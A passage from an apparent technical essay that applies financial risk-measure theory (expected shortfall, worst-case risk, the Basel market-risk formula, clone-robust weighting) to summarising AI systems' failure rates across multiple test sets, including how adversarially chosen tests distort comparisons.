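For these models, Average-ES is the equally weighted average risk divided by 0.4, and Max-ES is the worst-case risk divided by 0.4, so each ranks the models in the same order as the simpler rule it rescales.

Replicated Max-ES gives a new order, C, B, A, but it rises quickly as the list of tests grows. A system that fails 5% of the time on each of 20 distributions has a 64% chance of failing at least once per batch, so at α = 0.4 its replicated Max-ES is 100%. Wang and Ziegel warn that the measure may be "plainly uninformative" when there are too many scenarios.

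The four measures differ more clearly when harms vary in severity. Suppose 10% of a system's answers on one test distribution cause harm of 10, 30% of its answers on another cause harm of 3, and all other answers are harmless. At α = 0.4, the expected shortfalls are 2.5 and 2.25. Average-ES is about 2.4, Max-ES 2.5, integral Max-ES 4.0 and replicated Max-ES about 4.5. Integral Max-ES is much higher than Max-ES because it combines the more severe harms from the first distribution with the more frequent harms from the second.

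### Coherence and comonotonic additivity

Wang and Ziegel prove that Average-ES, Max-ES and replicated Max-ES are coherent, whereas integral Max-ES generally is not, because it can violate subadditivity.

Suppose a system has two faults, each of which causes harm of 1 on 20% of inputs from each of two test distributions. The faults affect different inputs in the first distribution and the same inputs in the second. At α = 0.4, each fault alone has an integral Max-ES of 0.5. With both faults, the system causes harm of 1 on 40% of inputs from the first distribution and harm of 2 on 20% of inputs from the second. The larger of the two distributions' quantiles is then 2 for tail shares below 0.2 and 1 for tail shares from 0.2 to 0.4. The average is 1.5, so the integral Max-ES of the pair is greater than the sum of the separate risks, which is 1. The Max-ES of the pair is exactly 1.

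Integral Max-ES is *comonotonic-additive*, but Max-ES is not. A measure has this property if the risk of two comonotonic losses together always equals the sum of their separate risks. Two losses are *comonotonic* if no change of state raises one and lowers the other. An example is the losses on a share and on a bond that falls in value only when the share price does. Neither holding offsets losses on the other, so combining them provides no diversification that would justify a lower total risk.

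Wang and Ziegel use yes-or-no losses to show that Max-ES can be less than this sum. Suppose an evaluator counts severely harmful answers as one loss and all harmful answers as another. These losses are comonotonic because every severely harmful answer is also harmful. The rates below are invented percentages.

| Loss | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful answers | 10 | 5 |
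| All harmful answers | 15 | 25 |
| Sum | 25 | 30 |

At α = 0.4, Max-ES is 10/40 = 0.25 for severely harmful answers and 25/40 = 0.625 for all harmful answers, a total of 0.875. For the combined loss it is only 30/40 = 0.75. The two losses have their maxima on different distributions, so Max-ES shows a diversification benefit even though neither loss offsets the other on any input.

The discount is arguably correct here. No mix of the two distributions produces both 10% severely harmful and 25% harmful answers, and the highest expected shortfall any mix can produce is 0.75. An evaluator who wants to bound the harm under an unknown mix therefore has little reason to require comonotonic additivity. A bank regulator may have more reason, since the property prevents traders from claiming a benefit for positions that lose money together.

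Wang and Ziegel nevertheless prefer integral Max-ES to Max-ES in theory because it is comonotonic-additive. For an evaluator, a better argument is that integral Max-ES is at least as high as the expected shortfall on any mixture of the distributions. The worst-case failure rate is also the highest rate on any mixture, but when harm is graded, Max-ES can be lower than the expected shortfall on a mixture.

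Wang and Ziegel give an example with two distributions. On the first, every outcome causes a loss of 1. On the second, a quarter of outcomes cause a loss of 2 and the rest cause none. With α = 0.5, expected shortfall is 1 on both, so Max-ES is 1. But on an equal mixture of the two, an eighth of outcomes cause a loss of 2 and half cause a loss of 1, so expected shortfall is 1.25. Integral Max-ES is 1.5, which is high enough to cover the mixture.

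The two measures may seldom differ much in practice. Wang and Ziegel calculated both for two share indices and two companies' shares between 1991 and 2018, using four scenarios that combined high or low volatility with a good or bad economy. The values were generally similar, perhaps because losses under one scenario were often worse throughout than under the others. During financial crises, both measures rose well above the ordinary expected shortfall. Of the four measures, only Average-ES and replicated Max-ES are both coherent and comonotonic-additive, but Average-ES can hide one bad distribution, and replicated Max-ES becomes useless when the list of distributions is long.

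### Maxima and weighted averages as building blocks

There are many other ways to combine several distributions. Wang and Ziegel asked what a coherent measure must look like if it depends on a loss only through its distribution under each Q_i. One can build such a measure in three steps:

- Calculate expected shortfall under each distribution, at one or more tail shares.
- Form one or more weighted averages of the results.
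- Take the largest of these averages.

The result is coherent whatever the distributions are. The converse, a theorem in their paper, holds if no outcome can come from more than one of the distributions and each distribution can be divided into parts of any probability. Every coherent measure of this kind then has the form above (allowing infinitely many tail shares and averages). Under those conditions, even replicated Max-ES, whose formula multiplies probabilities, can be rewritten in this form.

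For yes-or-no failures, this limits how the measure can treat each failure rate. Expected shortfall converts r_i into min(1, r_i/α), which rises steeply and then levels off. Weighted averages of expected shortfall over several tail shares give smoother curves of the same general shape. Under any one of these averages, an increase in a distribution's failure rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts at least as much as an increase from 21% to 22%.

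Squaring each failure rate, so that high rates count disproportionately, gives a measure that is not coherent because it violates subadditivity. If one fault affects 10% of inputs and another affects a different 10%, their squared rates are 0.01 each and sum to 0.02, but the squared rate for the two together is 0.04. The violation comes from the extra weight on high rates, which is the reason an evaluator might want the rule.

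More unusual measures become possible when the distributions overlap. Wang and Ziegel give the example 2E_P[X] − E_Q[X], in which a higher expected loss under Q appears to *reduce* the risk. The measure is coherent if no event is more than twice as likely under Q as under P.

Suppose a system fails on 4% of English requests and 12% of French ones. Test distribution P is half English and half French, and Q is three quarters English. The failure rates are then 8% on P and 6% on Q, and the formula gives 2 × 8 − 6 = 10%, which is the failure rate on a mix of one quarter English and three quarters French. The subtraction removes some of the English requests and leaves a valid probability distribution. If P and Q had no inputs in common, more failures on Q would lower the formula's result, which would violate monotonicity.

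Wang and Ziegel consider the general question for overlapping distributions unsolved, but they note that maxima of weighted averages of expected shortfalls are the only measures of this kind that stay coherent for every choice of distributions. An evaluator who expects to add or replace test sets can therefore use these measures without checking how the sets overlap.

### The Basel market-risk formula

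The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses both maxima and weighted averages in its capital rule for banks that use their own models. The main calculation is an expected shortfall with a 2.5% tail, taken from the most severe twelve-month period in a history going back to at least 2007.

Some of today's risk factors, such as the price of a recently issued security, lack such a long history. The bank therefore makes this calculation with a reduced set of factors and scales up the result by

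θ = max(current ES with all factors / current ES with the reduced set, 1).

The expected shortfall from the reduced set of factors must average at least 75% of the figure from the full set over the previous twelve weeks. If all the factors have a long history, θ is 1 and the stressed figure equals Max-ES, with each twelve-month period as one scenario.

The bank then repeats the calculation separately for interest rates, shares, foreign exchange, commodities and credit spreads, using the same stress period. The capital figure is

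0.5 × (stressed ES of the whole portfolio) + 0.5 × (sum of the stressed ES of the five risk classes).

Suppose the stressed expected shortfall is £100 million for the whole portfolio, £70 million for interest rates alone and £60 million for shares alone. The capital figure is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (70 + 60) = £115 million.

Subadditivity and comonotonic additivity explain the second half of the formula. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, £130 million is at least the portfolio's correct expected shortfall, however the losses in the two classes are related. Because expected shortfall is also comonotonic-additive, the portfolio's figure would be exactly £130 million if interest-rate and share losses always rose and fell together. The formula therefore averages a figure based on the bank's own estimate of diversification with one that assumes no diversification. The axioms explain why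 both halves make sense, but they don't determine the weight of 0.5, which the Committee had to choose.

Wang and Ziegel tested the stress adjustment on a portfolio of Apple and Walmart shares and another of BMW and Siemens shares. Each day they calculated expected shortfall from the previous 250 trading days (the ordinary figure) and compared it with the highest value from any 250-day window in the previous ten years (the stressed figure). The ordinary figure varied between 2% and 9% of the portfolio's value, while the stressed figure stayed between 6% and 9%. Just before the 2007 financial crisis, the ordinary figure was too low for both portfolios. It rose sharply once the crisis began, while the stressed figure rose only moderately.

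Taking a maximum over past periods made the requirement more stable and put capital in place before the crisis. But the result depended on which periods the history still included. The stressed figure for the American portfolio was high until 1998, when the crash of October 1987 dropped out of the ten-year history. The Basel rule keeps the 2007 crisis from dropping out by fixing the earliest year that the history must include.

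Not every part of the full rule is coherent. Wang and Ziegel describe a final step that takes the larger of the current figure and 1.5 times its 60-day average. Multiplying by 1.5 violates translation invariance, since a guaranteed extra loss of £1 million could eventually raise the requirement by £1.5 million instead of £1 million. The multiplier may be a sensible allowance for error in the bank's model, but that justification does not come from the axioms.

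The Committee also has a rule for risk factors that the bank can't model adequately. The bank must use a stress scenario at least as cautious as the main calculation, or the maximum possible loss if the supervisor does not accept the scenario. The worst case is therefore a fallback for when the evidence does not justify a less severe figure. The same principle could work for test distributions with too little data.

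In August 2026 the international standard still contained the 2.5% tail and the equal blend, in a version that took effect in January 2023. National adoption has been uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that the European Commission postponed these market-risk rules for two years, then in June 2026 adopted temporary changes for the three years from January 2027. The changes include a multiplier to offset higher capital requirements and were subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*, describes the same temporary changes, although the headline calls them a delay.

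Some banks that already operate under the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the market-risk reform, don't use this formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the calculation, over their own models. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect a reform inspired by softer American rules to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly. The Basel formula is a detailed example of how to combine several distributions, but the limited use of banks' own models means there is less experience of how well it works.

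## Which axioms hold for a finite list of test sets

The four axioms describe what happens when someone adds cash to a position, doubles it or merges it with another. The average, the worst case and expected shortfall satisfy them whatever the numbers represent. But an evaluator has reason to require an axiom only if its operation makes sense for an AI system's failure rates, which lie between 0 and 100%.

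### Monotonicity and the missing cash

Monotonicity applies unchanged. If one model fails no more often than another on every test distribution, its summary should be no higher. This axiom still rules out adding the standard deviation to the mean. If model B's developer removed every failure on D1, the mean would fall from 8% to 6.4%, but the standard deviation would rise from zero to 3.2 points, so the score would worsen from 8% to 9.6%.

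Translation invariance is harder to interpret. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, describe as critical the assumption that losses lie on a linear scale where zero separates losses from rewards. Adding cash to a financial position shifts it along this scale by the same amount in every state, but no ordinary change to an AI system shifts its failure rate by the same amount on every distribution. Subtracting 5 percentage points from each of model A's failure rates would make four of them negative. Adding 5 points to each would require a fault that affects 5% of inputs on every distribution, all of them inputs that the model currently handles correctly.

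Some finance researchers doubt the axiom for a related reason. They argue that a bank regulator should ignore a bank's gains, because only losses can leave its creditors unpaid. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) reviews results showing that a risk measure that ignores gains can't be translation invariant. Once a bank has enough cash to cover its largest possible loss, the measure reaches a floor and more cash doesn't lower it, but translation invariance requires it to keep falling. Failure rates always have this floor because they can't be negative, so they have no equivalent of gains.

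A more realistic fault, such as an outage that makes a share c of all requests fail, occurs independently of the existing failures. A failure rate r then becomes r + c − rc, because some of the affected requests would have failed anyway. With c = 10%, model A's rate rises by 9.9 points on D1 but only 7 points on D5.

This change scales r and then shifts it, since r + c − rc = (1 − c)r + c. Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, write translation invariance and positive homogeneity as a single axiom, ρ(aX + b) = aρ(X) + b. Setting a = 1 − c and b = c gives the effect of the outage. Model A's expected shortfall at α = 0.4 goes from 17% to 0.9 × 17 + 10 = 25.3%.

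The combined axiom is useful because it guarantees that a shared outage never changes the order of two models. The geometric mean does not guarantee this. Suppose one model fails on 0% and 50% of inputs from two distributions, and another fails on 10% from both. Their geometric means are 0% and 10%. After a shared 10% outage, the means are 23.5% and 19%, so the order reverses.

### Safeguards that scale every failure rate

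Positive homogeneity applies directly to failure rates when the multiplier is below 1. If a developer adds a filter that stops half of all failures on every distribution, Model A's rates become 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 15%, and a homogeneous rule halves the summary. Multipliers above 1 can produce impossible rates, since quadrupling A's rates would put D5 at 120%. Under the axiom, an evaluator can also switch from failures per hundred to failures per thousand without changing the ranking.

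Safeguards seldom work equally well on every test set. In Anthropic's long-conversation tests, for example, the consumer product's system prompt removed every child-safety failure but not every self-harm failure. The evaluator can't use homogeneity to predict how such a safeguard changes the summary, and has to recalculate the summary from the new rates.

### Two failure modes in one system

Of the four axioms, subadditivity keeps the clearest meaning. Suppose a system can fail in two ways, by leaking private data or by giving dangerous advice. On each distribution, the share of inputs with at least one of these failures is at most the sum of the shares for each. A monotone and subadditive rule preserves this bound, so the summary for all failures is at most the sum of the summaries for the two modes. If two teams each keep the summary for their own failure mode below 3%, the summary for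 the whole system stays below 6%.

The bound can be loose. Suppose all of model C's failures on D4 are leaks and all of those on D5 are dangerous advice. The worst-case risk is then 18% for each failure mode and 18% for both together, which is half the bound of 36%. The expected shortfall at α = 0.4 is 9% for each mode and 18% for both together, so in that case the bound is exact.

Quantiles are not subadditive, because the quantile for two failure modes together can exceed the sum of their separate quantiles. Suppose there are 15 equally weighted test sets and two failure modes, each of which affects 20% of inputs in a different set and none elsewhere. At a tail share of 10%, the quantile (often called the 90% quantile) is zero for each mode, because one set has only 6.7% of the weight. For both modes together it is 20%, because two sets have 13.3% of the weight. Two teams that each measured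 one mode could therefore both report zero for a product that fails on 20% of inputs in two test sets. Expected shortfall at the same tail share is 13.3% for each mode and 20% for both together, which is less than the sum of 26.7%.

Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, give an extreme example of this failure. Exactly one of several events must happen, and there is a bet on each event whose holder loses 1 if it occurs. If no event has a probability above α, the quantile of every bet is zero. Someone who treated the quantile as a fair price would take on all the bets for nothing and be certain to lose 1, which Pelessoni and Vicig call *incurring sure loss*. Similarly, suppose a system has 15 failure modes, and each causes failure on every input in its own test set and on none in the others. The 90% quantile is zero for every mode, but the system fails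 on every input.

They also prove that quantiles avoid sure loss if α is below 1/m, where m is the number of possible outcomes. This doesn't make quantiles more useful for a list of m equally weighted test sets, because the quantile for such a small α is just the largest failure rate.

### Averaging the tail correctly when there are few outcomes

Replacing the quantile with an average of the tail restores the bound only if the average covers exactly a share α of the weight. Acerbi and Tasche prove this with an example of two bonds that each default with probability p and never default together. The three possible states are a default on the first bond, a default on the second, and no default. The table below uses p = 3%, α = 4% and a loss of £100 on default.

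| Measure (£) | One bond | Sum for two separate bonds | Both bonds held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all losses at or above the quantile | 3 | 6 | 100 |
| Highest average loss over any event more likely than α | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 75 | 150 | 100 |

In the second row, the quantile for one bond is zero. Every outcome has a loss of at least zero, so the tail includes every outcome and the average is only £3. With both bonds, the quantile is £100 and the tail contains only defaults. Subadditivity fails because £100 is far more than £6, the sum of the two separate averages. For one bond, the 4% tail used by expected shortfall consists of the 3% chance of default and a 1% chance of no loss, which gives £75. On the 15 test sets, the careless average would give 1.3% for each failure mode and 20% for both.

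The measure in the third row is subadditive, but it can only average losses over whole states. For an event that includes one bond's default to be more likely than 4%, it must include another state. The highest average comes from adding the other bond's default, which still lowers the loss to £50. Dividing the no-default state into many small ones, for instance by recording the day's weather, would raise the figure to almost £75 without making either bond riskier. Acerbi and Tasche show that expected shortfall is the highest value this measure can reach under any such division, and that expected shortfall does not depend on the division.

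The first three measures also jump when α crosses 3%. Just below that level, all four give £100 for one bond. Just above it, the first three give £0, £3 and £50, while expected shortfall is still £99.67 at α = 3.01%.

### What law invariance means for a list

Finance researchers often add a fifth axiom, law invariance, under which two losses with the same distribution have the same risk. Santos and colleagues make the usual assumption that the probability space can be divided into parts of any size. Five test sets do not form such a space. If they have equal weights, two lists of failure rates have the same distribution only when one is a reordering of the other, so law invariance means that every test set counts equally. A system that fails on 30% of requests about nerve agents and 1% of requests about film trivia gets the same summary as one with those two rates swapped.

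When the weights are unequal, law invariance may not rule anything out. Suppose five test sets have weights of 51, 25, 13, 7 and 4%. No two different groups of these sets have the same total weight, so no two different lists of failure rates have the same distribution. Every rule is then law invariant, including one that returns only the failure rate on the fourth set.

Kou and colleagues use a weaker condition that suits test results better. In their framework, each scenario has its own data, and reordering the observations *within* a scenario must not change the risk. Likewise, shuffling the questions within a test set should change nothing. Under their condition, the evaluator can still treat swapping the failure rates of two different test sets as a real change.

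### Copying a test set

With equal weights, anyone can also change the result by adding tests. Suppose someone adds five copies of D1, which all three models mostly pass, and all ten test sets have equal weight. At α = 0.4, expected shortfall now averages the four highest failure rates. This gives (30 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 9.25% for model A and (18 + 18 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 9% for model C, so C overtakes A.

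| Copies of D1 added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 | 18 |
| Five | 9.25 | 8 | 9 |
| Ten | 6.5 | 8 | 6 |

Ten copies move model B from first place to last, though they add no new information about any of the models. The worst-case risks stay at 30, 8 and 18%.

Exact copies are easy to spot, but near-copies are common. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) mentions two tasks in the language benchmark GLUE that researchers recognise as similar. Copying can also be deliberate. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can submit any prompt to the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, as often as they like. A model's supporters could therefore raise its score by sending many similar prompts that it handles well.

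A rule is *clone invariant* if adding a copy of a test set leaves the summary unchanged. Marris and colleagues name the maximum and the minimum as functions that have this property and treat all entries alike, and they know of no other nontrivial ones. Any fixed blend of the two also qualifies. If such a rule is monotone, it can depend only on the lowest and highest rates. Suppose the failure rates are 2, 10 and 30%. Lowering the 10 to 2 gives 2, 2 and 30, and raising it to 30 gives 2, 30 and 30. Both lists add a copy to the list 2 and 30, so they have the same summary. By monotonicity, the original list has that summary too. The same argument applies to every intermediate rate in a longer list.

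Subadditivity then rules out the blends. Suppose one failure mode affects 10% of inputs on D1 and D2, and another affects a different 10% on D1 and 10% on D3. On these three distributions, a half-and-half blend of maximum and minimum gives 5% for each mode. Together the modes produce rates of 20, 10 and 10%, for which the blend gives 15%, more than the 10% that subadditivity allows. Any other blend that puts weight on the minimum fails in the same way. So the maximum is the only coherent rule that uses only the failure rates, treats all tests alike and ignores copies. Anyone who wants a milder rule has to use further information about the tests.

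### Splitting a test set

The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose D5 has two equal halves, one about common medicines and one about rare ones, and model A fails on 5% of the first and 55% of the second. Its failure rate on all of D5 is 30%. If the evaluator lists the halves separately, A's worst-case risk rises from 30% to 55%. The evaluator could keep splitting until each test set holds a single input. A system that always answers the same input in the same way would then have a worst-case risk of 100% if it failed on any input, so all three models would tie.

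Separating out patients who take rare medicines is worthwhile if they are a real group, because 55% is the figure that matters to them. But two evaluators with the same test items can get 30% and 55% just because one divided the items more finely, and a developer who knows this has a reason to keep test sets broad.

The results of equal-weight rules also change when a test set is split. If each of the six sets gets a sixth of the weight, model A's average rises from 7.6% to 11.3%, and its expected shortfall at α = 0.4 rises from 17% to 25.7%.

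### Fixing the weights on inputs

Both problems come from attaching weights to entries on a list. An evaluator can instead assign probabilities to the inputs before dividing them into test sets, then weight each test set by the probability of the inputs it represents. Six copies of D1 represent the same inputs as one, so they share its 20%, and model A's expected shortfall stays at 17%. The two halves of D5 get 10% each, which leaves the average at 7.6% and, in this case, the expected shortfall at 17%.

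Splitting the five distributions more finely can still raise expected shortfall, but only up to a limit. Model A's limit is 19%, its average failure rate divided by 0.4, which it reaches when every set is a single input. The rankings depend on how fine the split is, because splitting down to single inputs raises model B's figure from 8% to 20%. The evaluator therefore has to state the level at which failures should count as concentrated, such as medical topic, and keep to it when new test sets arrive.

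The same approach works for the worst case. The evaluator fixes a set of probability distributions over inputs that might describe future use, such as all mixtures of D1 to D5, with none of the five split. Listing the halves of D5 separately does not enlarge this set, so A's worst-case risk remains 30%. If the evaluator thinks some product might receive only questions about rare medicines, she can add that distribution, which raises the figure to 55% on the basis of a claim about use that others can dispute.

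Copying and splitting no longer matter, because new tests improve the estimate of a fixed quantity without changing it. But someone has to choose the probabilities. Records of past patients are a reasonable starting point for a hospital's scans, but a chatbot's developer faces the same difficulty as in choosing use weights.

### Weights from the distance between tests

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights that need less information. The benchmark's designer represents each test as a point in a space and supplies a measure of distance between tests. The method draws a ball of radius r around each test. All locations inside at least one ball have equal weight, and each location's weight is divided equally among the tests within distance r of it. A test's final weight is its share of the total.

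For example, if two tests lie at 0 and 10 on a line and r = 1, each has a weight of 50%. Adding a near-copy of the second test at 10.5 makes the weights 44.4%, 27.8% and 27.8%, so the second test and its near-copy together have 55.6%. Equal weighting would have given the pair 66.7%. An exact copy would have left the pair at 50%.

The method satisfies several axioms. Every test gets some weight, tests in symmetrical positions get equal weights, and near-identical tests get nearly equal weights. Slightly moving the tests changes the weights only slightly. Adding a close enough copy of an existing test barely changes the weights of tests more than 2r away.

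A stronger requirement would give a tight group of near-copies the same total weight as a single test in its place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with treating near-copies fairly. Suppose three tests lie close together and a fourth lies far away, so the three should share half the weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, that pair must count as one test, and the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. If the three are equally spaced, symmetry gives each 1/6. As the group shrinks, the three tests become practically identical in both cases, but in the first case one still has twice the weight of each of the others. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement.

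As a result, adding a copy of one test can still reduce the weight of a moderately similar test. With r = 1 and tests at 0 and 1, each test has 50% of the weight. Adding an exact copy of the test at 0 cuts the weight of the test at 1 to 44.4%. Equal weighting would cut it to 33.3%, but someone could still exploit the smaller loss by adding many copies.

Calculating the weights exactly may require checking a number of regions that doubles with each added test, but random sampling gives a good approximation. By the sampling formula, about 4.4 million points per test are enough to estimate the weights of 12 tests to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. The proofs cover Euclidean distance, and the symmetry property fails for distances measured along a grid of streets.

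The choice of distance is a bigger problem, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave it to the user. The user could measure similarity by topic, by format or by which models fail each test, and each choice gives different weights. Distance also doesn't measure importance, so a test on an obscure topic gets a full share if it resembles no other test. These weights are a sensible default when the only alternative is 1/n. They work with the average or expected shortfall, but not with the maximum, which ignores weights.

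### Ratings from games between models and tests

Marris and colleagues describe another approach, Nash averaging (2018), which treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a test. With failure rates, the model player wants a low rate and the test player a high one. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Each model's rating is its average result under the test player's equilibrium weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one.

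For the three invented models, the test player puts a weight of about 18.5% on each of D1, D2 and D3 and 22.2% on each of D4 and D5. The ratings are 8.3% for A and 8% for both B and C.

Marris and colleagues list Nash averaging as clone invariant. This is true if the method selects the same equilibrium after copying, but the most evenly spread equilibrium can change when the list grows. Here, five copies of D1 move A's rating from 8.30% to 8.18%, which is too small a change to affect the order. Marris and colleagues point out the same problem for a more general kind of equilibrium, and designed deviation ratings to avoid it.

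A *deviation rating* measures how much a player's average payoff would change if the player always used one particular strategy while the others kept to an agreed pattern of play. The method finds the pattern that minimises the largest such gain, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this maximum, and repeats for the rest. Each round is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The ratings are unique, and Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of a strategy does not change them, for any number of players. Chatbot Arena, for instance, could be treated as a three-player game between two models and a prompt.

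These methods are better suited to leaderboards than to release decisions. Nash averages depend on which models are included. If B is removed, the test player moves all the weight to D4 and D5, and A and C tie at 18%. Deviation ratings stay the same if every model's failure rate on one test rises by the same amount, so, like regret, they don't reflect failures that all the models share.

### Dropping full subadditivity

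Kou and colleagues weaken the theory of coherent measures by requiring subadditivity only for losses that rise and fall together within each scenario. They call the resulting rules *natural risk statistics*. To compute one, an evaluator sorts the data within each scenario, takes a weighted sum of all the sorted values, and reports the highest result over a chosen set of weightings. The class includes quantiles and the older Basel formulas that combined quantiles from several periods.

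Kou and colleagues mainly object that law-invariant coherent measures are not robust. A regulator needs two banks with the same holdings to report nearly the same risk, even if their models and data differ slightly. But these measures give larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones, so one wrong observation can distort them without limit. Kou and colleagues prefer *median shortfall*, the median of the tail, which equals the quantile at half the tail share. For model A at α = 0.4, median shortfall is 4% and expected shortfall is 17%.

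This argument is somewhat weaker for failure rates because they can't exceed 100%. With five test sets and α = 0.4, one wrong rate can shift expected shortfall by at most 50 points, which is still a lot. A median would protect the evaluator against a broken test set, but it would also hide a real failure rate of 30% on D5, and the evaluator can't tell from the rate alone whether it is real. Checking the answer key for D5 is safer than using a rule that ignores that test set's rate.

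Kou and colleagues also argue that mergers can create risk. If Barings Bank had put its Singapore business into a separate company, they write, that unit's collapse in 1995 would not have bankrupted the whole bank. They add that spreading investments may not help when losses have extremely heavy tails. Both are reasonable objections to subadditivity for banks, but neither applies to a list of failure rates. Two failure modes together can't ruin more inputs than the sum of what each ruins alone, and a loss of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail. Their weaker axiom also gives no bound for modes that affect different test sets, the case in which quantiles failed.

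### Coherence for the losses that exist

The usual definition of coherence also assumes that the risk measure applies to every sum and multiple of the losses, but an evaluator has only a few models with a few failure rates each. Pelessoni and Vicig define coherence for any set of losses, however small, using *imprecise probability*, which allows a range of probabilities instead of requiring a single one. The reported figures are coherent if there is a set of probabilities under which each figure is its model's highest expected loss.

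This condition can detect errors that the four axioms miss. Suppose one model fails on 10% of inputs from D1 and none from D2, another does the reverse, and an evaluator reports a summary of 4% for each. These summaries violate none of the four axioms, because neither model dominates the other and the evaluator reports no figure for a sum or a multiple. But under any mix of D1 and D2, the two models' failure rates sum to 10%, so at least one is 5% or more, and no set of weights can justify both figures. With finitely many losses and outcomes, a linear programme can check the condition on a table of published results.

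The definition also applies directly to yes-or-no events, giving upper limits on their probabilities. Subadditivity then means that the upper limit for "a leak or dangerous advice" is at most the sum of the separate limits, an interpretation that doesn't require a failure rate above 100%.

If the reported figures are incoherent but avoid sure loss, Pelessoni and Vicig describe a standard correction, the *natural extension*, which gives the highest coherent figures that nowhere exceed the original ones. This correction can be dangerous for safety work because it can lower a reported risk. For example, model C has one failure mode on D4 and another on D5. At a tail share of 20%, the quantile is zero for each mode alone and 18% for both together. The natural extension keeps the two zeros and lowers the combined figure to zero.

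Pelessoni and Vicig note that a regulator may refuse any correction that lowers a figure. The evaluator must then raise the figures for the two modes until they add up to at least 18%. The evaluator could coherently assign 9% to each, or 18% to one and nothing to the other. In a similar example with two financial losses, one twice as large and the other twice as likely, they conclude that the right division is "not so evident".

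## Test sets chosen against the model

The axioms assume that the list of test distributions exists before anyone tests a model. People who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour often build the list as they go, guided by the model's mistakes. The failure rate they report then depends on how they searched as well as on the model.

Tests can be chosen against a model in three ways. An attacker may pick the worst distribution from a fixed list, a tester may search for each model's failures separately, or a developer may collect one model's failures and use them to test others. Only the fixed list makes worst-case risk coherent for every model tested.

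### An attacker with a fixed list

*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021) treats risk as a function of both the loss and the set of scenarios used to assess it. It starts from the observation that two firms usually report different expected shortfalls for the same portfolio because they model the market differently.

Two of their conditions carry over to test results:

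- Adding a test distribution to the list never lowers the summary.
- If one model does no worse than another on every distribution on a list, its summary over *that list* is no higher.

The maximum is the only rule that meets both conditions, returns the plain failure rate for a single distribution, and returns c for a model that fails at rate c on every distribution. For example, model A's highest failure rate is 30%, on D5. Its summary on D5 alone is 30%, so by the first condition its summary on D1 to D5 is at least 30%. A model that failed at a rate of 30% on every distribution would have a summary of 30%, and A does no worse than that model on any of them, so by the second condition A's summary is at most 30%.

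The first condition is open to dispute. Adding a sixth distribution on which model A never failed would lower its equally weighted average from 7.6% to 6.3%, and Fadina and colleagues accept that a risk manager may want such a result to lower the summary figure. It shouldn't lower the figure when an attacker chooses the distribution, because the attacker can still choose any of the original five.

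### A separate search for each model

In the example below, model G fails only on inputs where model F also fails, so G's failure rate is never higher than F's. The percentages are invented.

| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| G | 20 | 25 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose one tester tries F on only T1 and T2 and reports a worst-case risk of 40%, while another tries G on all four topics and reports 60%. This violates monotonicity, and no set of weights can justify the two figures, because G's average is no higher than F's under any weights. The second condition above does not help, since it compares two models on the same list.

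Subadditivity can fail too. Suppose half of F's failures on each topic are leaks of private data and the other half are dangerous advice. One team looks only for leaks and another only for dangerous advice. Both stop at T2, and each reports 20%. A third team that looks for both and reaches T4 reports 70%, which is more than the 40% sum of the other two rates.

Testers can restore the comparison by searching the same set of distributions exhaustively for both models, which gives 70% for F and 60% for G. Nobody can do this for all possible conversations, so in practice they have to settle for equal effort. How well this works depends on how they search:

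- If they choose the topics in advance and use the same ones for both models, monotonicity holds exactly. On T1 to T3 the figures are 40% and 30%.
- If they draw two topics at random for each model separately, the average result is right, at about 54% for F and 44% for G. But G gets the higher figure in a quarter of cases.
- If they let the model's answers guide the search, equal effort guarantees nothing. Suppose they start at T1 and move right for as long as the failure rate rises. With F they stop when the rate drops at T3, and they report 40%. With G they go on to T4 and report 60%.

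Testers can partly fix this with little extra work by running every model on every distribution found in any of the searches. F's results then include its 70% failure rate on T4, even though testers found T4 while searching for failures in G. The ranking of two models can still depend on which other models the testers searched, much as minimax regret depends on which models are in the comparison.

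### One model's failures as a test for others

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate questions. Model H fails on 50 of them and model K on 200, including 25 that H also fails. If the developer keeps only H's failures as a test set, H fails on 100% of it and K on 50%. H looks twice as bad as K, although it fails on a quarter as many of the candidates.

The finished set is a fixed list, so the axioms hold for any other models the developer tests on it, but not for H. If the developer had halved H's failures before the selection, positive homogeneity would require H's score to halve, but H would still have failed all 25 questions then selected.

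The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they selected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, in this way. Contributors first put each question to several leading language models. It went on to human reviewers only if the models failed to answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review, and the organisers published 2,500.

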